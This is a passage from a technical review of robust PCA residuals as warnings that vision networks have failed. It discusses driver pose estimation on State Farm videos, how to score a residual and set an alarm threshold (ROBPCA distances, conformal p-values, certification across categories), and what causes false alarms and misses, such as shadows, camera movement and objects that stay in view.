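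The posted code also appears to contain an error. The solver should set singular values below its threshold to zero, but the line meant to count the values above the threshold counts all of them. The code then subtracts the threshold from every value, so the small ones become negative instead of zero, and nothing forces $L$ to have low rank. Lőrincz and colleagues do not say whether they ran the code as posted.

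The post tests the code on a video of a shopping mall, and its writer noticed "echoes" of people in the output. The echoes were much weaker with GoDec, a related method with a noise term, and the writer thinks the noise term is probably the reason. The comparison cannot confirm this, because GoDec also fixed the rank at 2 and did not share the code's faulty line.

### Two networks and a rule about steering wheels

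The pose network's output was extremely noisy from frame to frame. The researchers smoothed the elbow and wrist positions with the group fused lasso, which replaces a noisy series with one that stays constant except at a few moments when all its values may jump together. They gave more weight to positions with higher scores. For one driver, the jumps matched the activity changes in the Kaggle labels almost perfectly, and the researchers say the other videos can give similar results.

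A second network, a region-based fully convolutional network, drew boxes around hands, and a small classifier labelled each hand left or right. The classifier often confused the two. The group therefore looked for frames in which the networks agreed and the answer was easy to check. In "safe driving" frames both hands are on the wheel, so the system accepted a frame if it met these conditions:

- The pose network gives high scores.
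- The hand detector finds at least two hands, also with high scores.
- A wrist from the pose network lies close to the edge of a hand box.
- The line from the elbow to that wrist points towards the centre of a hand box.
- Both hands are in the region of the wheel.

Stricter versions require the wrist to be closer to the box or the conditions to hold over several frames. In the accepted frames, the pose network identifies the left and right hands, and the classifier can learn to tell them apart on the wheel.

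The next step extends this to the other activities. In all but a very few frames, drivers in the collection keep at least one hand on the wheel. If the classifier can recognise that hand as the left or the right, the other hand must be the opposite one. The group also requires the pose network to support this conclusion.

The method needs a small amount of labelled data. The group used the "safe driving" label to find its starting frames. They suggest that a steering-wheel detector, which they did not build, could replace the label, and they point to more than 2,000 pictures of steering wheels in the image collection ImageNet.

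### From a warning to a corrected pose

Lőrincz and colleagues follow one frame through the whole process. The driver is in a very unusual pose, and the whole arm differs strongly from the average grey of that part of the picture. The low-rank part cannot reproduce the arm, so the arm stands out in the residual, which serves as the warning.

On the same frame, the pose network fails on both arms. The hand detector finds both of the driver's hands, but the classifier labels them both as right hands.

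One of the hands is on the wheel. The classifier was trained on hands in that position, so the system treats that hand's label as correct and changes the other hand's label to "left". It then writes both hand positions into the pose network's heat maps. The network's later stages use these maps, so a strong response at the correct hand also affects where the network places the wrist and elbow. The new pose is visibly better. The system keeps the frame with its corrected pose as a training example.

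The rule about the second hand applies only if the pose network supports it. In this case, the pose network had failed on both arms, and the group does not explain what counted as support.

### What one frame can establish

A large residual and a failed pose occurred together in this frame, but that could easily happen by chance. If the residual were large in 10% of frames and the pose network independently failed in 10%, both would occur in about 1% of frames, or 224 of the 22,424, so an example would be easy to find. The noise in the pose network's output suggests that failures were not rare.

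The group did not report how often pose estimation failed in frames with large residuals or how often it failed in the others, and both numbers are needed to show a connection. They judged the residuals by eye and gave no detection rate, false-alarm rate or alarm threshold. They also did not say how to turn the residual image into a single score.

They also do not compare the residual with the scores that the networks already produce. If the pose network gave low scores to both arms in the example frame, a threshold on those scores would have raised the same alarm without robust PCA. The impossible pair of right hands was another warning sign, and checking for it would have taken almost no computation.

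The Kaggle labels can't be used to measure failures because they describe what the driver is doing, not where the joints are. Someone would have had to mark the correct joint positions by hand. Lőrincz and colleagues point out that the labels are also unreliable descriptions of what the driver is doing. One image labeled "safe driving" shows a driver looking at the passenger and laughing.

None of the conditions for accepting or correcting a frame uses the residual, and the rules would give the same output without robust PCA. The group presents the residual as a warning in the worked example and the discussion, but describes no procedure in which a large residual triggers a correction.

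### Do supporting components make the system less fragile?

Lőrincz and colleagues argue that outlier detection, together with networks that can support each other, makes deep learning less fragile. The worked example is some evidence for this. When the pose network missed the arms, the hand detector still found the hands, and its boxes were good enough to repair the pose. The rule about the wheel added a fact that neither network had used.

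But the example also shows both networks making errors on the same frame. The networks support each other best when their errors are independent. If each fails independently on 10% of frames, both fail on only 1%. If the same unusual poses cause both to fail, they could fail together on as many as 10% of frames, and neither could be relied on to correct the other there. Shared failures seem most likely on the frames that the residual flags. The group does not report how often the two networks failed together.

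Agreement between the networks can also be misleading. If the classifier labels the driver's right hand on the wheel as the left, the rule labels the other hand as the right. This gives the expected one left and one right hand, but both labels are wrong. Writing them into the heat maps could produce a pose that matches the hand labels but has the arms swapped.

The rule fails whenever a driver takes both hands off the wheel, which is rare in this collection but may be more common elsewhere. Two other people were also in the car, one of them operating the camera next to the driver. If the detector picks up a passenger's hand, the rule could assign it to the driver.

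The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that a simple rule can repair some of the networks' errors in a setting with strict regularities. The example does not show that robust PCA contributed to the repair, or that the rule fixes more errors than it introduces.

### Training on corrected frames

Corrected frames could be very useful for training because they show the network cases it got wrong. Networks are often trained on their own high-scoring outputs, but these mostly come from images they already handle well. A small set of difficult side views might considerably help a pose network trained mostly on frontal ones, and nobody would have to mark the joints by hand.

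A wrong correction does more damage in training than in a single frame, because the network learns the error as correct and may later repeat it with a high score. High scores are among the conditions for accepting new frames, so the error can then help select more wrong examples. Many State Farm images are also nearly identical frames of the same movement, so a rule that fails on one will probably fail on its neighbours and add dozens of copies of the same error to the training set.

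An earlier system for learning from video had some protection against this. Roth, Bischof and colleagues (2005) start with a very simple object detector and pass the data it collects to a robust learning method, which trains a better detector. Robust methods can tolerate some bad examples by giving less weight to examples that differ from the majority. But frames chosen for their large residuals are unusual by design, so a robust learner might discard the good corrections along with the bad ones. Checking a sample of the corrections by hand would be a safer way to find out how many are wrong.

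Lőrincz and colleagues did not test whether the benefit outweighs the risk. They describe collecting examples for the pose network but give no measurements of the network before and after training on them.

The group later set stricter conditions for agreement in *Deep Gestalt Reasoning Model* (Lőrincz, Fóthi and colleagues, 2017). The size of the hand boxes must be plausible for the length of the forearm, and each wrist must have the same left or right label as the nearest hand. These conditions must also hold in the frames before and after, and the motion between frames must support them. This would remove some accidental agreements, although a consistent swap of left and right could still pass. The group used 300 videos filmed in everyday settings and a single State Farm frame, and checked the improvements by hand. None of the conditions uses a robust PCA residual.

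A search for later work by the group found no measurement of how well the residual predicts failures. *Towards Reasoning Based Representations*, a 2018 journal article by the same six researchers, is the most likely to contain one. Lőrincz (2018) cites it in slides on self-training.

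## Scoring an image and setting the alarm threshold

Lőrincz and colleagues judged their residual images by eye, but an automatic warning needs a single number for each image, called the residual score, and an alarm threshold.

### Four ways to score a residual

The simplest score is the $\ell_2$ norm of the image's column in $S$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This score combines the size of the deviations with the area they cover, so 100 pixels that are off by 60 give the same score (600) as 10,000 pixels that are off by 6. It also depends on resolution. If a new camera has twice as many pixels in each direction, the same raised hand covers four times as many pixels and its score doubles.

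Another option is the share of the image's pixels that are non-zero in $S$, but on real images $S$ is often not sparse. Peng, Kang and Cheng (2016), in *A Fast Factorization-based Approach to Robust PCA*, ran three solvers on 15 surveillance videos and found that between 59% and 99% of the entries were non-zero. On a video of pedestrians, the share was 59% with one solver and 89% with the inexact augmented Lagrangian method, which the Budapest group also used. Many of these entries are probably tiny, so a useful count would include only pixels above some minimum deviation, which someone has to choose.

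Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, divide each photograph of an industrial product into 37 × 37 patches and compute a projection residual for each patch from the features of DINOv2, a pretrained image network. They score the photograph by averaging the 14 largest residuals, or the top 1%. A small defect would barely change an average over the whole photograph, while a score based on the single largest residual could depend on one noisy patch.

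They also compared several percentages by how well the score separated defective products from normal ones. On three product categories from the MVTec collection, the AUROC was 0.957 with the largest residual, 0.967 with the top 1% and 0.962 with the top 5%. On four categories from another collection, VisA, it was 0.904 with the largest, 0.910 with the top 0.5% and 0.881 with the top 5%. The best percentage for sparse pixel residuals may differ.

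A fourth option is to score only the part of the residual inside the detected person or box. The table compares all four on invented frames of 100 × 100 pixels, in which the driver's box covers 4,000 pixels.

| Frame | $\ell_2$ norm | Non-zero share | Mean of top 1% | $\ell_2$ norm in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised hand (300 pixels off by 60) | 1,039 | 3% | 60 | 1,039 |
| Lorry outside the window (1,500 pixels off by 40) | 1,549 | 15% | 40 | 0 |
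| Flicker across the frame (8,000 pixels off by 5) | 447 | 80% | 5 | 283 |
| Glint on a watch (10 pixels off by 200) | 632 | 0.1% | 20 | 632 |

The raised hand ranks second by the overall norm, third by the non-zero share and first by the other two scores. Restricting the score to the box excludes the lorry, which helps if the lorry does not affect the pose network.

The drawback is that the detector supplying the box may be wrong. If it misses the driver, there is no box to score, and a missed driver is one of the failures the warning should catch. A fixed region around the driver's seat would avoid this problem. A score restricted to the box also ignores the surroundings, and Lőrincz and colleagues blamed the surroundings when their detector labelled a horse under a desk as a dog.

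### The handwritten digit test

Kang, Peng and Cheng (2015) tested the column norm on handwritten USPS digits in *Robust PCA via Nonconvex Rank Approximation*. They combined 190 images of the digit one with 10 of the digit seven. Each image has 16 × 16 pixels, so the matrix had 256 rows and 200 columns. Their version of robust PCA replaces the nuclear norm with a non-convex function that approximates the rank more closely.

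They computed the $\ell_2$ norm of each column of $S$ and dropped all values below 4. All ten sevens remained, along with four ones written differently from the rest. Counting only sevens as targets, the detection rate was 100%, the false-alarm rate was 4/190, or about 2%, and 10 of the 14 flagged images were sevens. But the four ones were unusual too, so they are false alarms only if the purpose is to find sevens. The test did not include a digit classifier, so it gives no detection rate for predicting a classifier's errors.

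The threshold of 4 is uncalibrated. Kang and colleagues say they applied it "for visual quality", to clear small values from a chart of the same 200 images. They did not try it on new digits, and they tuned a solver setting separately for each experiment.

Peng and colleagues repeated their test with a different algorithm and a cut-off of 5, and again found all the 7s and several unusual 1s. The result therefore does not depend on one solver, but both tests used the same easy data, in which nearly every image shows the same simple shape.

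### A second distance, inside the subspace

An image can have a residual of zero and still be very unusual if it contains the shared patterns in amounts that never occurred in the reference set. In the earlier two-pixel example, the reference images (10, 10), (20, 20) and (30, 30) lie on the diagonal. The image (120, 120) also lies on the diagonal, so its residual is zero, although it is far brighter than any reference image.

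Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden (2005), in *ROBPCA*, therefore measure two distances. Despite its name, ROBPCA does not split the data into a low-rank and a sparse part. It fits a centre $\mu$ and a subspace to the majority of the data, with the subspace's $d$ directions as the columns of $U$, and its residual is a projection residual. For an image $x$, let $t = U^{\top}(x-\mu)$ be its coordinates along those directions, and let $l_j$ be the variance of the normal data along direction $j$. The score distance and the orthogonal distance are

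$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{t_j^2}{l_j}}, \qquad \text{OD} = \|x - \mu - Ut\|_2.$$

The score distance measures how far the image lies from the centre within the subspace. Dividing by $l_j$ means that a large movement counts for less along a direction in which normal images vary a lot. The orthogonal distance is the length of the projection residual. In the two-pixel example, the variance along the diagonal is 200, which gives these values:

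| Image | Score distance | Orthogonal distance | Name in ROBPCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 30) | 1 | 0 | Regular observation |
| (120, 120) | 10 | 0 | Good leverage point |
| (30, 10) | 0 | 14.1 | Orthogonal outlier |
| (120, 100) | 9 | 14.1 | Bad leverage point |

A "good" leverage point is good only in the sense that it lies along the subspace and does not tilt the fit. For a warning system it may be as worrying as the other outliers, and a threshold on the residual alone would miss it. The same distance can be added to robust PCA by using the amounts of the shared patterns in a column of $L$ in place of $t$.

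Deng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis via Discriminant Sample Weight Learning*, add the total distance from the centre as a third measurement. Its square is the sum of the squared distance inside the subspace and the squared residual. An image with a distance of 9 inside the subspace and a residual of 9 is 12.7 units from the centre, so it exceeds a limit of 10 even though neither part does. Unlike ROBPCA, their method does not divide by the variance along each direction.

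Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst warn that both distances are misleading if outliers have already tilted the subspace, because the model may then fit those outliers well. ROBPCA therefore fits the majority of the data first, an approach that *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) describes for robust methods in general.

Hubert and colleagues give an example with 39 petrol samples, six of which contained added alcohol. With two components, ordinary PCA flagged only one of the six, barely above the cut-off, while ROBPCA flagged all of them. In another example, with 180 glass samples, ROBPCA separated a large group near the end of the series. Someone had cleaned the detector's window before the last 38 measurements, and ROBPCA had correctly detected this change in the instrument.

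### Setting a threshold by hand, by quantile or by formula

The cut-offs of 4 and 5 in the digit tests were chosen by hand, by looking at the scores and picking values that seemed to separate the unusual images from the rest. This method is quick, but it doesn't estimate how often new normal images will trigger the alarm, and someone has to repeat it whenever the resolution or the solver changes.

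The next simplest choice is a quantile of normal scores. The user scores a set of normal images and sets the threshold so that, for example, 5% of the scores lie above it. These images should not be the ones used to fit the subspace, because their residuals would be smaller than those of new images. The set also has to be reasonably large. With 99 independent normal images and the threshold at the fifth-highest score, the false-alarm rate averages 5% over repeated samples, but its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points.

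With fewer images, a formula can fill in the tail of the distribution. The classical Q-statistic is the squared length of the projection residual, $Q = \|r\|_2^2$. If the normal data follow a multivariate normal distribution, $Q$ is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, and a scaled chi-squared distribution $g\chi^2_h$ approximates it well. Hubert and colleagues credit this approximation to Box (1954). The distribution has mean $gh$ and variance $2g^2h$, so matching it to the normal images gives

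$$g = \frac{\text{variance of } Q}{2 \times \text{mean of } Q}, \qquad h = \frac{2 \times (\text{mean of } Q)^2}{\text{variance of } Q}.$$

Suppose $Q$ has a mean of 100 and a variance of 400 on normal images. Then $g = 2$ and $h = 50$. The 97.5% point of a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom is 71.4, so the threshold is 2 × 71.4 = 142.8, and about 2.5% of normal images should exceed it.

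A few outliers among the supposedly normal images can inflate the mean and variance, and so raise the threshold. ROBPCA guards against this by estimating the mean $\hat m$ and standard deviation $\hat s$ of $\text{OD}^{2/3}$ from the most tightly clustered part of the data. It uses $\text{OD}^{2/3}$ because this is roughly normal if $Q$ is roughly scaled chi-squared. It then sets the cut-off at $(\hat m + 1.96\,\hat s)^{3/2}$. For clean data with the same $g$ and $h$, the cut-off is about 11.95, whose square is again about 142.8.

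The cut-off for the score distance is the square root of the 97.5% point of a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.72 for two directions and 4.53 for ten. This assumes that the coordinates $t$ are normally distributed. The cut-off for each distance flags about 2.5% of ordinary images, so a system that warns when either distance is too large has a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

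These assumptions are doubtful for video of a driver, because a driver who spends most of the time in a few postures produces several clusters of frames instead of a single normal distribution. The formula for $Q$ is even harder to justify for the sparse residual, because it assumes a sum of many small, normally distributed contributions, and the sparse residual is meant to contain a few large deviations and zeros elsewhere.

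### The conformal p-value

Conformal prediction avoids assuming any particular distribution by using only the rank of the new score. Suppose there are $k$ normal calibration images with scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and a new image has the score $s$. Its p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{k+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration images that score at least as high as the new one. The system warns if $p$ is no larger than the chosen alarm level $\alpha$.

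If the new image is also normal and all $k+1$ images are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, then the new score is equally likely to take any rank. It has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of being the highest, a $2/(k+1)$ chance of being among the two highest, and so on. Under this rule, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the scores.

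With $k$ calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(k+1)$, reached when the new score is higher than every calibration score. A 5% alarm level therefore needs at least 19 calibration images, and a 1% level needs at least 99. With four images, the smallest p-value is 20%, so a system with a 5% level would never raise an alarm, giving it a false-alarm rate of zero but no ability to detect unusual inputs.

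The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over the calibration sets the user might have collected. With 19 calibration images, the system warns whenever a new score exceeds the highest calibration score. There is a $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%, chance that none of the 19 scores came from the top tenth of normal scores. The false-alarm rate would then be above 10%, and the user could not tell this from the calibration scores.

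The method must also score the calibration images and the new image in the same way. One option is to run robust PCA on a single matrix containing the $k$ normal calibration images and the new image, since it treats all columns alike. Another is to fit the subspace beforehand to a separate set of images, which also avoids a full decomposition for every new image.

### Why neighbouring frames do not count separately

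Frames from one video are not exchangeable, because some orders are more likely than others. A driver's hand moves smoothly in the original video but jumps around in a shuffled one. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis* that a video's background is close to low-rank because its frames are strongly correlated. This correlation makes robust PCA suitable for video, but it also makes the conformal p-value unreliable.

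A 1% alarm level requires at least 99 calibration frames, but at 30 frames per second, 99 consecutive frames cover only 3.3 seconds and may show a single posture under the same lighting. If the driver later shifts in the seat, nearly every frame could score higher than all 99 and trigger a false alarm. If the calibration frames instead include an unusual movement, their high scores could raise the threshold enough that similar movements later trigger no alarm.

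Calibration frames should therefore come from separate drives, with each drive contributing either widely spaced frames or one summary score. Nineteen frames from 19 drives give better evidence about a new drive than thousands of frames from one. Even then, the new drive has to resemble the others, so calibrating on 19 daytime drives would not justify the threshold at night.

### A 20% alarm level that gave 34% false alarms

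Thai and Nguyen measured what happens when new images differ slightly from the calibration images. For each of the 15 product categories in MVTec and the 12 in VisA, they took four or eight normal "support" images, fitted a PCA subspace to their DINOv2 features, and calculated conformal-style p-values. They obtained each calibration score by leaving out one support image and fitting the subspace to the rest. They repeated this with five random choices of support images.

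The support images stayed clean, but the test images had noise, blur, altered brightness and contrast, or JPEG compression. With four support images, the only usable alarm level below 40% is 20%. The table gives the false-alarm rates at that level.

| Change to the test images | MVTec | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34.1% | 13.3% |
| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 14.5% |
| Blur | 21.9% | 14.4% |
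| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 14.6% |

The noise was mild, with a standard deviation of 5% of the brightness range. On VisA, no change pushed the false-alarm rate above 20%, so corruption does not always cause extra false alarms. But detection was also lower on VisA, at about 60% of defective products compared with 88% on MVTec.

A poor score alone does not explain the false alarms, since the AUROC was 0.937 on clean MVTec images with four support images. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even if every score rises and the old threshold becomes too low. In the median MVTec category, noise raised the scores of normal images by only about 4%. Categories with larger increases in score generally had larger increases in false alarms. Thai and Nguyen note that this correlation is partly built in, because both quantities are calculated from the same scores.

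False-alarm rates also differ widely between products, which an average doesn't show. On noisy MVTec images, the median category had a false-alarm rate of 21.5%, but a quarter of the categories had rates of roughly 48% or more. Doubling the number of support images to eight reduced the overall rate to 28.1%, which is still too high, especially since the strictest usable level with eight images is 11.1%.

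The scoring was also inconsistent, because the calibration scores came from subspaces fitted to three images and the test scores came from one fitted to all four. Correcting this raised the false-alarm rate on clean MVTec images from 21.2% to 25.7%.

### Certifying a threshold for something new

A factory may want a threshold that works for a product it has not seen yet, and a carmaker would want one that works for a new driver. Thai and Nguyen ask how many categories a tester must check to promise, with 95% confidence, that the average false-alarm rate for a new category is at most $\alpha$.

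The lower limit on the number of test categories comes from a worst case. Suppose that every normal image triggers an alarm in a share $q$ of categories, and none does in the others. The average false-alarm rate is then $q$, and a tester who checks $n$ independent categories has a $(1-q)^n$ chance of seeing no false alarms. With $q = 20\%$, this chance is 5.5% for 13 categories and 4.4% for 14. To rule out a rate above 20% with 95% confidence, the tester therefore needs at least 14 categories. The minimum is 29 for a rate above 10% and 59 for a rate above 5%.

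These numbers are minimums that assume no false alarms in any tested category. The rule Thai and Nguyen use is more cautious and requires at least 60, 240 and 958 categories. More photographs of the same products do not help, because in the worst case all images of one product behave alike.

They had only three or four categories left for certification after using the others to choose candidate thresholds. As the calculation predicts, their procedure could not certify a threshold in any of its 960 configurations, so it defaulted to never issuing a warning. When they treated individual images as the independent units, they had 72 to 191 units and could certify a threshold in 37% to 60% of cases. But that result applies only to more images of products already in the collection, not to a new product.

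The driver videos have the same limitation, because the State Farm collection shows only 26 drivers. If each driver counts as one independent unit, 26 could be enough to certify a 20% limit but is too few for a 10% limit. Certification would use every driver, and the result would still apply only to drivers who resemble those 26.

The limits apply to methods that assume nothing about how false-alarm rates vary between categories. A statistical model of that variation could reduce the number needed, but someone would have to check the model. Thai and Nguyen also tried rescaling and pooling the normal scores of all other categories, without certifying anything. At a nominal 5% level, the false-alarm rate was 7.5% on MVTec and 6.0% on VisA, with detection rates of 40% and 32%. This may be good enough for a warning that only prompts a person to take a second look.

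### What conformalized robust PCA guarantees

Yuan and colleagues combine conformal prediction with robust PCA, but their guarantee concerns the missing entries of a matrix. It doesn't cover how often a normal image triggers an alarm, so it doesn't directly solve the threshold problem.

Their method starts with a matrix in which some entries are missing. It fits robust PCA to part of the observed entries and sets aside the rest for calibration. It removes the calibration entries that look corrupted and measures how far the remaining ones are from the low-rank estimate. It then uses those errors to put an interval around the estimated low-rank value at each missing entry. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the guarantee is

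$$\mathbb{E}[\text{average coverage}] \ge 1 - \alpha - \mathbb{E}[\Delta] - \mathbb{E}[\xi].$$

The average coverage is the share of missing entries whose true low-rank value lies inside its interval. The term $\Delta$ is the error from estimating how likely each entry was to be observed, and $\xi$ is the total weight of the corrupted entries left in the calibration set.

This guarantee doesn't cover several things a warning system needs. The intervals are for $L$, so they don't bound the size of $S$ or the norm of any one of its columns. Coverage is averaged over entries, so it could be much worse in a particular frame. The theory also assumes that the low-rank matrix is fixed and that only the choice of observed and corrupted entries is random, so the guarantee doesn't extend to new frames. When no pixels are missing, as in ordinary video, Yuan and colleagues set the coverage to 1 by convention.

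The method works for its intended purpose. In simulations with a 90% target, coverage was about 90% when 10% of the entries were corrupted and about 88% when 30% were. In a 200-frame surveillance video, the researchers hid 5% of the entries and reported coverage close to the target on 50 randomly chosen test pixels. On face photographs, the intervals were wider around the eyes and mouth, where the low-rank estimate is less certain. A residual score could give such areas less weight, but it would still need its own threshold.

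### Why most warnings can be wrong

When failures are rare, most warnings can be false even if the threshold gives exactly the intended false-alarm rate. Suppose a pose network processes 10,000 frames and gets the pose wrong in 100 of them. The warning detects 80% of these failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate on the other 9,900 frames. It therefore catches 80 failures, misses 20 and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 14% of its warnings are correct.

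In general, if a share $\pi$ of frames are failures, the detection rate is $D$ and the false-alarm rate is $F$, the share of warnings that are right is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If failures occurred in 10% of frames instead of 1%, 64% of the warnings would be correct, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates. Results from a test collection can therefore look much better than results in use. On the noisy MVTec images, 86% of the alarms were correct despite the 34.1% false-alarm rate, because about 70% of the test images showed defective products. If only 1% had shown defective products, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 2.5% of the alarms correct.

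The 5% false-alarm rate in the driver example is harder to achieve than it looks, because calibrating on normal frames limits false alarms only on those frames, and a network can also read unusual frames correctly. Suppose 500 of the 9,900 correctly read frames are unusual and half of them trigger the alarm. Together with 5% of the other 9,400, that makes 720 false warnings, and only 10% of all warnings are right. Controlling the false-alarm rate directly would require a calibration set of frames that the network reads correctly, including unusual ones, and someone would have to check its output on each of them.

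If 1% of frames are failures and the alarm catches 80% of them, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.8% for half the warnings to be right. A conformal threshold at that level needs at least 123 calibration images, and therefore at least 123 drives if each image has to come from a separate one.

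## What the pixel residual misses and what sets it off falsely

A calibrated threshold limits how often ordinary frames trigger the alarm, but it doesn't help if the residual measures the wrong things. For the residual to work as a warning, normal content has to stay in the same pixels. Unusual content has to be brief, cover little of the frame, differ in brightness from whatever it hides, and affect the network's output. Each cause of false alarms or misses below breaks at least one of these assumptions.

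### Colourful clothes and small objects

Robust PCA puts a brightly coloured sleeve in $S$ because the sleeve covers a small part of the frame, moves with the arm and stands out from the seat behind it. But the pose network may have been trained on thousands of bright sleeves and locate the arm without difficulty, in which case the large residual raises a false alarm.

Suppose a sleeve covers 800 pixels of a 10,000-pixel frame and differs from the low-rank part by 60 grey levels at each pixel. In another frame of the same size, a phone covers 60 pixels and differs by 100. The residual norms are √800 × 60 ≈ 1,697 for the sleeve and √60 × 100 ≈ 775 for the phone. If the phone causes a detection error and the sleeve does not, the score wrongly ranks the sleeve frame as the more unusual of the two.

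| Score | Sleeve | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ norm | 1,697 | 775 |
| Non-zero share | 8% | 0.6% |
| Mean of top 1% | 60 | 60 |
| Mean of top 0.5% | 60 | 100 |

The phone would need a contrast of 219 grey levels to match the sleeve's norm. If the driver in the bright sleeve picks up the phone, the norm rises only from 1,697 to about 1,865, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the sleeve will probably miss the phone. Averaging the top 0.5% of residuals ranks the phone above the sleeve, but it would rank a 50-pixel reflection that is off by 200 grey levels above both.

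The decomposition handles small objects well, and in the four-pixel video it isolated a single pixel. The phone is missed in the later scoring step, which combines contrast with area.

The reference set also affects how much clothing raises the score. If it comes from one driver's video, the shirt appears in every frame, so most of it goes into the low-rank part and only the moving sleeve is left in the residual. If it contains other drivers instead, an unusual shirt could raise the score for the whole drive.

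### Lighting and shadows

The decomposition can handle even dimming across the whole scene, because the dimmed image is a weaker copy of a pattern it already has. Shadows are harder to handle because they have edges and change shape with the direction of the light, so a few patterns may not cover them all. A new shadow that darkens 2,000 pixels by 40 grey levels has a residual norm of about 1,789, which is larger than the sleeve's.

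The Extended Yale B collection, which has frontal photographs of 38 people under 64 lighting conditions each, shows this effect on faces. *Provable Self-Representation Based Outlier Detection in a Union of Subspaces* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2017) mixed all 64 images of one person with 10 images of other people and looked at the ten images that each of several methods ranked as most unusual. Since there were exactly 10 images of other people, a method missed one of them for every image of the main person in its top ten.

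Most of these false positives were images under extreme lighting. You et al. explain that large shadows move an image out of the subspace containing the person's other images. They show the top tens as pictures and give no counts, so the test does not provide a false-alarm rate.

They do give figures, averaged over 50 random trials, for a similar test that used one person's 64 images and at most one image of each outsider. The share of outsiders is 35% in their table but 25% in their text.

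| Method | What makes an image unusual | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OutRank | Low similarity to other images, pair by pair | 0.536 |
| CoP | Low similarity to other images, pair by pair | 0.556 |
| $\ell_1$-thresholding | Large weights needed to build it from other images | 0.844 |
| LRR | Large error when building it from other images | 0.857 |
| DPCP | Poor fit to one subspace | 0.952 |
| REAPER | Poor fit to one subspace | 0.964 |
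| Outlier pursuit | Non-zero column in the residual | 0.972 |
| R-graph (their own) | Built partly from other unusual images | 0.986 |

The two pairwise methods did little better than chance. Images of two people under the same lamp can have more similar pixel values than images of one person under different lamps. Methods that fit a subspace did much better because a person's images under varied lighting lie close to a subspace.

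Outlier pursuit is the whole-image version of robust PCA. The test did not include the pixel version, so these figures are only indirect evidence about $S$. They are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned every method's settings for this experiment. The task was also to detect a stranger's face, not an error by a network.

The simplest fix is to include varied lighting in the reference set, as in the lobby video, where the low-rank part captured the main lighting changes. Another is to add a third component to capture false defects caused by uneven light and shadows. In *A Single Image Is All You Need*, Moradi, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe several inspection methods that do this, but they do not measure how many false alarms the extra component removes. The component could also absorb faint deviations that the alarm should catch.

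### Camera movement

Robust PCA compares each pixel with the same pixel in other frames. When the camera moves, each pixel shows a different point in the scene, and the background is no longer a mixture of a few patterns. In a frame of 100 × 100 pixels with a vertical edge between two areas that differ by 60 grey levels, a one-pixel sideways shift changes 100 pixels by 60, which gives a residual norm of 600. With ten such edges the norm is about 1,897, so a slight knock to the camera produces a larger residual than the sleeve does.

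Robust alignment by sparse and low-rank decomposition (RASL) estimates the movement together with the split:

$$\min_{L,S,\tau}\ \|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X \circ \tau = L + S.$$

Here $\tau$ contains one transformation per image, such as a shift or rotation, and $X \circ \tau$ is the set of transformed images. The algorithm warps the images with its current guess of $\tau$ and approximates the effect of a small change in $\tau$ as linear. It solves the resulting convex problem, updates the guess and repeats.

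*Iterative Grassmannian Optimization for Robust Image Alignment* (2013) reports that RASL works very well despite large lighting changes and partly covered objects, as long as the aligned images are mixtures of a few patterns. *Sparse And Low Rank Decomposition Based Batch Image Alignment for Speckle Reduction* (2014), which uses the method on retinal scans, states that the linear approximation holds only for small misalignments. RASL is also slow. *Jointly Aligning Millions of Images with Deep Penalised Reconstruction Congealing* (2019) points out that every step needs a computationally heavy SVD, while a faster least-squares method tends to align less well.

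A variant in *Partial Sum Minimization of Singular Values in Robust PCA* (2015) leaves the largest singular value out of the penalty, because perfectly aligned images of one object should form a single pattern. In one example with only three images, the variant found the outliers correctly and aligned the images more accurately than RASL.

Warping a whole frame can correct for a shaking camera, but not for a driver turning around, because the driver's new outline is not a shifted copy of the old one. Tests by You and his co-authors on the Coil-100 collection, which shows each object from 72 angles five degrees apart, give some idea of how much rotation hurts detection. When half the images were of other objects, outlier pursuit reached an AUROC of 0.908 and their own method 0.997. They suggest that views of a turning object lie on a curved surface, which a flat subspace fits poorly.

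For a camera that keeps moving, Vaswani and colleagues mention incPCP, a near-real-time version of robust PCA with extra rules of thumb for jitter and panning. It suits surveillance cameras better than a camera fixed inside a car, where masking the window would be simpler because the cabin stays still and only the view outside moves.

### Objects that stay in view

Robust PCA treats whatever persists as normal. In the four-pixel video, the first pixel was 60 instead of 10 in one of the five frames, and the method put the difference of 50 in $S$. With the same $\lambda$, it would still do so if the pixel were 60 in three frames. With four such frames, that split gives an objective of 160.2, which is higher than the 158.1 from leaving the entire video in $L$. If the pixel is 60 in all five frames, that value is part of the background and $S$ is empty.

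The same data as in the three-frame result could come from a dark object. Suppose the pixel is normally 60, and a dark glove lowers it to 10 in two frames. Robust PCA again takes 10 as the background, because the nuclear norm grows with brightness, and marks the three normal frames instead of the two with the glove. One dark object can therefore cause misses and false alarms in the same video.

Vaswani and colleagues give a general limit on how long an object can stay still. If it stays still for a share $b$ of the frames at a time, its matrix has a rank of about $1/b$. Once that is lower than the background's rank $r$, the data don't determine which of the two belongs in $L$. An object should therefore occupy any one pixel in less than $1/r$ of the frames. For an 860-frame video with a background of rank 10, the limit is 86 frames, about as long as each activity lasts in the State Farm videos.

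Robust subspace tracking can relax this limit, because a hand that stops moving after the opening frames does not immediately become background. The guarantee for ReProCS, a tracking method that Vaswani and colleagues helped develop, holds even if an object covers a pixel for up to a fixed share of each later batch of frames, whatever the background's rank. It requires the background to change slowly and the deviations to be large.

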